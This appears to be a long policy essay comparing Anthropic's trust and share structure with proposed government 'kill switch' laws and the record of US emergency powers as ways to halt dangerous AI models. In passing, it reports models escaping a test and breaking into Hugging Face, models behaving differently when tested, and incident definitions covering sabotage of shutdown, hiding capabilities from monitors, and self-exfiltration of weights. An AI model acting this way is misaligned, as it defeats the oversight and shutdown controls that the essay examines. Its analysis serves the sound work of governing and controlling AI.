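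The share also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. This notice helps guard against one of the easiest ways to escape a shutdown power, moving the model to another company. But the trustees get only a warning, and neither example covers the ordinary release of a new model.

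### Whether the trust can block decisions

Most of the evidence suggests that the trust cannot block important decisions. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, says that the Class T share has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, except electing and removing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing also expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. However, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said that the trust could block important decisions.

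The trustees had one real veto under the charter in force in early October. As loops found, nobody could convert their share into ordinary stock without their consent. This let them protect their own position, but to block anything else they needed their directors to vote against it.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the board to make the most important decisions. The trustees' job was to handle long-range issues, for example by ensuring that managers had reasons to test models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in daily decisions, and it has never presented the trust as a means of shutting down AI systems.

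*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. A board can normally overrule its managers without such a requirement, but it first has to know that a decision is coming.

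### The co-founders' share

Anthropic's public share sale closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new charter gives one Class F share to a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing new stock cannot dilute this voting power. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their say over the controlling vote.

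The co-founders decide by majority how to vote the share. If they have no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of co-founders at their company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, each departure concentrates control, and if only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes.

KSL reported that once the co-founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. This division should not matter much while the trust still chooses four directors, because a hostile buyer could win only the other three seats. It would matter more if the trust were gone too, because a buyer with most of the votes would then need two annual elections to gain a majority of the seven seats.

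Zinner reports that one of the four seats that make up the trust's majority needs an additional approval. That approval probably comes from employees other than the co-founders, who hold Class E shares that vote only on certain limited matters. If so, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, the same number as the co-founders, and the employees could decide which side has the majority.

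### If management refused a halt

Suppose the trustees believe that a new Claude model is helping people make biological weapons. They want the company to withdraw it, but the chief executive thinks they are wrong and keeps it running.

The trustees would first need evidence. Morley and colleagues explain that an agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. On these terms, the trustees should normally be able to get test results, but they might not get records of how customers were using the model. They might also have to ask the company to pay for the experts who would check its work.

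Anthropic might not have the evidence either. Gadinis notes that it has warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

Next, the trustees would have to persuade the board. They have the right to elect four of its seven directors, but in early October they had only three, because one had resigned in May and they had not replaced him. Shareholders had chosen the other three, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The chief executive could therefore have defeated a halt even if all three of the trust's directors had voted for it. The new charter may have changed this rule, but the example shows how holders can lose their majority when a seat goes unfilled.

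If the directors they had elected sided with management, the trustees could remove them and elect others. Four trustees are in office, so if they decide by majority, three would have to agree. They would also need candidates willing to join a board during a dispute with its chief executive. The new directors would owe duties to the company, so they could not simply follow the trustees' orders. They would have to judge the evidence themselves and weigh the danger against the cost to shareholders.

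The seat that needs additional approval could cause another delay, because the board might be tied again if the employees refused to approve the trustees' candidate. Some employees would probably welcome a director who took the danger seriously, while others might worry about a halt's effect on their shares.

If the new board ordered a halt and the chief executive still refused, the board could dismiss him. But the co-founders elect three directors, so they could keep him on the board, and he would still have a say in how they voted their 50.1%. Staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

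Anthropic's financial commitments would add to the pressure. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to exhibits to the October filing, Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long halt to an important model would therefore reduce revenue when the company needed it to pay suppliers, and might also reduce its financing. The board could feel this pressure even though public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders.

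The whole process could take weeks, and the model could keep running until the board acted. A share with a direct right to halt the model, like the one the four developers might create, would skip most of these steps. The trust's defenders could fairly reply that the trustees would seldom have to go through the whole process, since directors who know they can lose their seats have a reason to listen early. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the trustees had this influence.

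### Changing or ending the trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could impose a change without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power.

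The second route should have closed by February 2026, when the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. The third route is the override Anthropic called a "failsafe". Anthropic wanted the trust to be hard to undo, but it included the override because it doubted that anybody could get such a new arrangement right at the first attempt.

The company's charter did not contain this override in early October 2026. loops found only a procedure for converting the trust's share, which required both the trustees' consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops presumed that the trust agreement separately allowed a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

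If such an override still exists and needs 75% of the general vote, the co-founders' new share protects the trust very well from outside investors but leaves it exposed to the co-founders. The other shareholders together have only 49.9%, so they could not remove the trust without the co-founders. The co-founders have 50.1% and would need another 24.9%, or about half of the remaining votes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing as letting the co-founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If so, the trustees' position now depends on two groups of insiders, both of whom might object to an expensive halt. The employees could also protect the trust by refusing to help the co-founders weaken it. Stokel-Walker stresses that any change would be hard because several parties would have to agree.

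The trust's share has no expiry date, so the power will not lapse through neglect. According to KSL, if the share disappeared or passed to somebody not bound by the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. They would still have to balance profit against that purpose, but no independent body would choose most of them.

#### The unpublished agreement

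The most important rules are in the trust agreement, which was not public on 7 October 2026, according to loops. The Wall Street Journal still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October. Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits on 26 October, but the press coverage does not make clear whether the agreement was one of them. The prospectus does describe some of the rules, including how trustees are chosen.

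A separate voting agreement was also unpublished in early October. loops raised the possibility that it binds the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the trustees may have less freedom than the charter suggests. Publishing both documents would be little burden to Anthropic and would let outsiders check who can amend the trust and by what majority.

#### Who can enforce it

Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the trust agreement can be enforced in court by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They do not give the percentage or the period. They also do not mention any enforcer who represents the public, although a Delaware court may be able to appoint one.

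This arrangement is poorly suited to enforcing a halt, because the company has little reason to sue trustees who let its own model run. A large shareholder might sue if it feared a disaster would destroy the value of its investment, but most shareholders would be more likely to sue over a halt that cost them money.

According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the share sale, before a small dilution from extra shares. Their shares carry no general voting rights, but the enforcement right described in 2023 depends on how much equity a stockholder owns, so either company might qualify. Google also sells rival AI models, so it could have a commercial motive to demand a halt as well as a financial motive to oppose one. A founder who copied this arrangement should add an enforcer with no stake in the company or its competitors.

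### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees have chosen their own successors since then, by majority vote. Only one of the original five remains. The rows of this table do not show who replaced whom:

| Trustees in 2023 | Trustees in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair), head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), in the same job |
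| Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation | Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank |
| Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center | Christopher Stubbs, Harvard physicist and government adviser on national security |
| Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Ben Bernanke, economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve |
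| Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | Vacant |

Turnover was even faster than the table suggests. *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益* (杨, July 2026) still listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, as a trustee. By late October he was no longer listed. At least nine people have therefore held the five seats in about three years. At that pace, the founders' priorities could fade much faster than in the earlier example with five-year terms.

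The trustees' expertise has also changed. In 2023 they included Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the filing still lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have.

These changes do not prove that the trust has drifted from its purpose. A physicist who advises the government on national security can probably follow the evidence on weapons risks. Anthropic stressed Bernanke's experience of leading the central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, which could be useful to a body that may have to act quickly under pressure. But someone who joined a few months ago has little first-hand knowledge of why the founders created the trust or how earlier trustees used it.

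Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Morley and colleagues explain that this makes trustees re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also let a majority remove a dissenter by waiting for the term to end. If all five seats were filled and two trustees pressed for a halt, the other three could decline to reappoint them and choose people more comfortable with the company's plans. Longer, staggered terms would give dissenters more protection.

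Management also has a voice in choosing new trustees. Under the 2023 design, trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. They must now give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Neither rule gives management a veto, but trustees who value a good working relationship with management may avoid candidates it dislikes.

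### The debate over its strength

Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's current membership supports this description, and so does its indirect power, because trustees who cannot order a halt may have less reason to recruit people who specialise in deciding when one is needed.

Other critics worry about how much depends on a few individuals. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also thought the co-founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. When Bernanke joined, Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that critics still questioned the structure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected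 the share sale to put growing pressure on the structure.

Anthropic defends the trust by pointing out that ordinary company law lets only stockholders elect, remove and sue directors. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but the public cannot dismiss them. The trust is therefore meant to make a majority of the board answer to people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold up the design as an example for others.

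Morley and colleagues defend the compromises in that design. They say the founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The lawyers therefore had to protect investors as well as the mission, and the stockholders' override was one way to do that. Their explanation is useful, but they are describing their own work for a client.

The company makes a more personal argument for the co-founders' share, describing them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Unlike any successors, they remember why they created the trust. In a letter in the prospectus, the co-founders recall that the company gave up substantial revenue by holding back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards. This is some evidence that they will give up revenue for the sake of caution. It is little evidence about the trust, because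 the letter presents the delay as the company's own decision.

The trust seems best suited to a conflict in which investors want a risky release and the co-founders do not. Gadinis describes the argument that directors elected by a trust could comfortably withstand a falling share price, and the co-founders' votes add further protection. But he thinks this structure can only protect the company's promises, and that the company must still fulfil them by monitoring its models and reporting its failures. The trustees have at least one public outlet for such reporting, a commentary at the end of Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026). The company intends to publish the report every year.

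If the co-founders drifted from the mission, the trust would be much weaker. The trustees would have to find willing directors and perhaps win the employees' approval, while the co-founders controlled the remaining seats and might be able to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the co-founders have left. By then all the original trustees may have left too, and successors who want to know what the co-founders feared will have to rely on a stated purpose that does not mention halting anything.

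## Shutdown powers held by governments

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust exist because the companies agreed to them, and neither can stop a competitor's model. A legislature can give an official the power to halt any developer's system without the developer's consent. But officials change with elections and reshuffles, so a government also has to bind each new holder of that power to its original purpose.

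### How public law binds officeholders

An American official has only the powers that the Constitution or a statute grants. A statute normally specifies what the official must find before using a power (the trigger) and what procedure to follow. The same wording applies to each new officeholder. A company harmed by an order can ask a court to set it aside on the grounds that the official lacked evidence, went beyond the statute or acted arbitrarily.

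Judges sometimes look behind an official's stated reason. In 2019 the US Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. He had said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed that he had wanted the question since taking office and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The court sent the decision back because the reason seemed "contrived". Finch's developer could cite this case against a secretary who invoked safety to help a rival. But a year earlier the same court upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his hostile remarks about Muslims, because the government had a plausible security reason. The government would usually have a plausible security reason for halting an AI system too.

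A failure to act is much harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can override this presumption by statute. If the statute only says that an official "may" order a halt, a citizen who thinks Heron is dangerous will probably lose in court. A purpose trust can at least name an enforcer to bring that case.

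Public law also differs from a trust in how easily its terms can be changed. The founder of a trust sets the terms once, and later holders must follow them unless the document or a court allows a change. A legislature can narrow, redirect or repeal a power by an ordinary vote, even after the members who created it have left, and one Congress generally cannot stop the next from doing so. Officials must follow the statute, but later legislators need not share its original purpose. This helps when a computing threshold goes out of date, because nobody has to persuade a judge that the old purpose has failed. It also means that a developer that cannot persuade the official can lobby the legislature instead.

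### The proposals in late 2026

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although by then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will have the majority.

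California is at an earlier stage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September, as Ruskin (2026) reported in *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*. The order asked experts to explore how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models, but it gave nobody shutdown power. Their recommendations appeared on 18 November. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

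The table compares the bill with the Governor of California's official summary of the recommendations, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | "The state", with no office named |
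| On what finding? | That a "covered incident" has occurred | That there is an emergency |
| For how long? | No limit | No limit mentioned |
| With what review? | The company can petition the Secretary within 48 hours and a federal appeals court within 60 days | None mentioned |
| Is misuse addressed? | Only indirectly: the action must be "proportionate", and the Secretary must report it to Congress | Not mentioned |

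The full Californian report goes further than its summary and includes detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authorities, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The guidance is not binding unless legislators enact it.

### What counts as an incident

Under the federal bill, a covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming" (deliberate attacks on a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing:

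- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

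Only the second of these requires harm. The bill gives serious examples of a loss of control, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but does not limit the definition to them. An office assistant that reorganised a customer's files without permission might qualify. A secretary looking for a pretext could therefore find one fairly easily, though the word "proportionate" should rule out shutting down an entire model over an incident that minor.

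The same trigger is too narrow for the danger that worried the four developers. The Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a test showing that Heron 3 could help amateurs make biological weapons would not be enough. Unless Heron also hid something or escaped control, the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only when describing the graduated controls that the department should consider requiring companies to build.

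The bill may not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes testing and applies to systems offered to others. The department's lawyers could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the models had left by the time they reached Hugging Face, and that one of the models was already on sale. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Adding a sentence to say that an escape from a test counts as an incident would settle the matter.

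The bill would probably not have authorised the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A weakness that researchers find by testing is not a covered incident under the bill. But this narrow trigger would do little to restrain the government, because the bill leaves the broader export control law unchanged and the department could issue the same order again.

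The bill separates the parts that need updating from the part that states the danger. Every year the department would revise the definitions of the companies and systems the law covers. At first these would be systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill delegates only these definitions, so Congress would have to vote to change what counts as an incident, although Roll Call reported that the department would decide that too. A private founder could sensibly copy this division, which lets holders keep up with technology without letting them redefine the purpose.

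### Review, secrecy and enforcement

A company that receives an order must obey while it appeals. The Secretary has five days to answer its petition, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Requiring obedience first makes sense if a system is out of control, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no end date for the order, so a mistaken halt could last as long as the court takes to rule.

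Appeals courts also normally work from the record the agency compiled. In the census case, the challengers used a trial court's procedures to obtain internal documents that exposed the Secretary's reasoning. Finch's developer might not be able to do the same. The bill also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. This exemption protects trade secrets and recipes for pathogens but leaves journalists with less information. The report to Congress would help, but the bill sets no deadline for it and doesn't require the Secretary to report a decision to leave a dangerous system running.

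Officials may also receive information late. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were loose for only four days. California's experts propose cutting the state's own deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost. They also suggest that the state, rather than the company, might assign auditors to each developer. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they assess. A secretary or governor who relied on friendly auditors could fail to order a halt that was warranted without breaking the law.

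A developer that ignored a federal shutdown order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's contractual commitments for the year after September 2026 average about $194 million a day, so a developer in that position might prefer the fine to a long halt. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined what would happen if officials tried to cut off an uncooperative company's electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. Officials might also not know which data centre the system was using, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection failed. The realistic route would be through the courts. Colgan and colleagues criticise current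 proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism is a little harsh on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to build and maintain shutdown controls and let inspectors check compliance, but their analysis describes well what would happen if those controls failed.

### California's choice of trigger

California's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost. The federal bill has no such condition, which protects a cooperative developer from an official who wants to shut it down as a warning to others. The condition could also cause delay, because a company can keep promising to fix a problem without ever refusing. A statute could avoid this by treating failure to contain the system within a set number of hours as a refusal.

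Another Californian design, a ballot initiative described in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*, would create a specialised commission that could issue emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic harm". In limited circumstances, the commission could also delay some expansions of a model's capabilities, and each year it would decide whether to certify the company's plans for protecting the public. Because the harm need only be imminent, the commission could act on a warning, whereas the federal bill requires an incident to have occurred already. The commission would also judge how close a disaster had to be to count as imminent.

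Federal legislation might weaken whatever California adopts. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast does not list shutdown orders among the barred subjects, but a state that could not require audits or reports would often not know when to order a shutdown. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, but no revised bill text has followed.

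Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published on 23 November, describes three state and federal proposals, none of them law, and argues that they depend on somebody being able to recognise an imminent catastrophe. The federal bill names an official, lists the measures and defines the incidents, which answers most of the questions about kill switches that Frazier and Lisa Klaassen raised in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It is weakest on when a halt is justified, because its definitions let the Secretary act on a trivial loss of control but not on an alarming test result.

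### The record of American emergency powers

American presidents have been handing emergency powers to their successors for decades. When a Senate committee examined these powers in 1973, it found four declared emergencies still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a president who declares an emergency to identify the statutory powers they will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president tells Congress, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. Each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

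The renewal rule has ended few emergencies, because the president who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them. More than forty emergencies were in force in 2025. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. In the annual notices, presidents give the reasons that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the 1981 agreements. Each renewal may be defensible, but together they have turned a response to a hostage crisis into a permanent basis for sanctions.

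Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different law, that such votes were unconstitutional. Two years later Congress changed the law to require a resolution that the president can veto, so ending an emergency against the president's will now takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him the full amount. Both houses voted to end it, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. In 2023 Congress passed a resolution to end the Covid-19 emergency, and President Biden signed it although he had opposed it.

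The check that Congress designed in 1976 lost most of its force because of a court case on an unrelated issue. A founder who relies on a single override could see it weakened in the same way.

Presidents have also used emergencies to get around an expiry date. When the law authorising export controls lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going by declaring an emergency and renewing it annually until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. That replacement is the law behind the June order against Anthropic. Most people would probably agree that the country needed export controls in those years, but the episode shows that an expiry date achieves little if the holder has another power that does the same job.

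### The tariff cases

The emergency law most relevant to a shutdown power is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, because Congress wrote a purpose limit into it. The president may use the law only to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and its powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose". Presidents had mostly used it to freeze assets and block transactions when, in February 2025, President Trump became the first to use it for tariffs, initially on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing migration and drug trafficking. In April he added tariffs on nearly every country, citing trade deficits.

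Importers and several states sued, and in May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs. It applied the purpose limit to the first group, reasoning that a tax on ordinary imports does not "deal with" drug smuggling but only pressures foreign governments to do so. The appeals court also found the tariffs unlawful, by seven votes to four, as did the Supreme Court on 20 February 2026, by six to three. Both higher courts relied on a simpler ground, that the power to "regulate" imports did not include these tariffs. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the emergencies were real.

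The tariff case is a partial success for limits written into statutes. The courts stopped a president from using a power for something Congress had not authorised, and three of the six justices in the majority were Republican appointees. But this took a year, during which the government collected well over $100 billion in tariffs. On the day he lost, Trump turned to a 1974 trade law that allows temporary tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

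In the ruling, the judges were also more comfortable deciding what actions the statute allowed than whether the threat was genuine or the purpose proper. By analogy, a court might readily stop the Secretary from using the AI Kill Switch Act to make a company hand over its weights, a measure the bill does not list. It would be slower to reject the Secretary's finding that Finch had escaped its developer's control. Drafters of a shutdown statute should therefore write as much of the purpose as they can into the list of permitted measures and into triggers that a judge can check.

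Law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks that the executive can invoke at will", in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin urges Congress to start enacting constraints now. Several recent reform bills would reverse the default by ending an emergency after about thirty legislative days unless Congress voted to continue it.

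Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, applies the worry to AI, fearing that concern about catastrophic risks will make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has happened. The federal bill partly meets this objection by requiring an actual incident, but that requirement causes the delay described above. A preventive trigger like the one in the ballot initiative is more open to the objection.

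The AI Kill Switch Act limits duration less strictly than the National Emergencies Act, which at least requires a president to sign a new notice every year. Making a halt lapse after thirty days unless Congress approved it would be too strict, because a divided Congress could free a dangerous system by doing nothing. A better rule might require the Secretary to publish a new finding every thirty days and give the court a deadline for reviewing the first one. The halt would stay in force until the court ruled.

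### Where the comparison is weak

Emergency sanctions mostly burden foreigners, who cannot vote and often struggle to sue. Few Americans notice when a president renews the Iran emergency. A halt to Heron would immediately anger its users and investors, and its developer could afford good lawyers, so the government would be much less likely to renew it out of habit. A declared emergency also lets the president use well over a hundred statutory powers, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary act against one company after one kind of event.

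More importantly, the record on emergency powers is almost entirely about officials who did too much. It contains hardly any evidence about officials who should have used a power but were too timid, too busy or too friendly with an industry to do so. For a shutdown power, failing to act may be the more dangerous error. Someone who learned only from the tariff cases would tighten every condition for using the power, and might make a warranted halt impossible.

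### The case for elected control

Supporters of public control can accept most of this record and still prefer a secretary to a trustee. Halting a system used by hundreds of millions of people affects far more people than any trust's founders, and letting a dangerous one run may affect everyone. People who bear the consequences have a claim to choose who decides and to dismiss anyone who decides badly. Nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its trustees. Jackson objected on similar grounds to OpenAI deciding alone about GPT-6.1 Astra.

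The case for giving governments shutdown powers applies even if officials are no wiser than trustees. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on California's recommendations, said that the cafeteria at an AI company now faces more oversight than its models do, according to Newsroom America. A food inspector does not have to be a better cook than the staff. The inspector has a duty to the public, follows published rules and can close any kitchen in the city, even if its owner would never have agreed to an inspection.

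The public may also be more supportive of halts than developers assume. Frazier cites a September 2026 poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. But respondents gave up nothing by supporting a pause in a survey, and some might feel differently if their own AI assistant stopped working.

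Elections are an imprecise way to supervise a power that officials rarely use, because voters choose a president on the economy and many other issues and may never see the evidence for a halt. Local interests can also distort an elected official's judgement, as the Hershey case suggests. Control can change hands faster in government than on a private committee, where staggered terms slow down a hostile appointer. A new president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security on the first day.

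An elected government has a better claim than any private holder to decide what a shutdown power should be for, and to change that purpose later. This makes a government less suitable for a founder who mainly wants the purpose to stay fixed. But the claim belongs to the legislature that votes on the change in public. A secretary who quietly uses the power for something else has no more democratic authority to do so than a trustee has.
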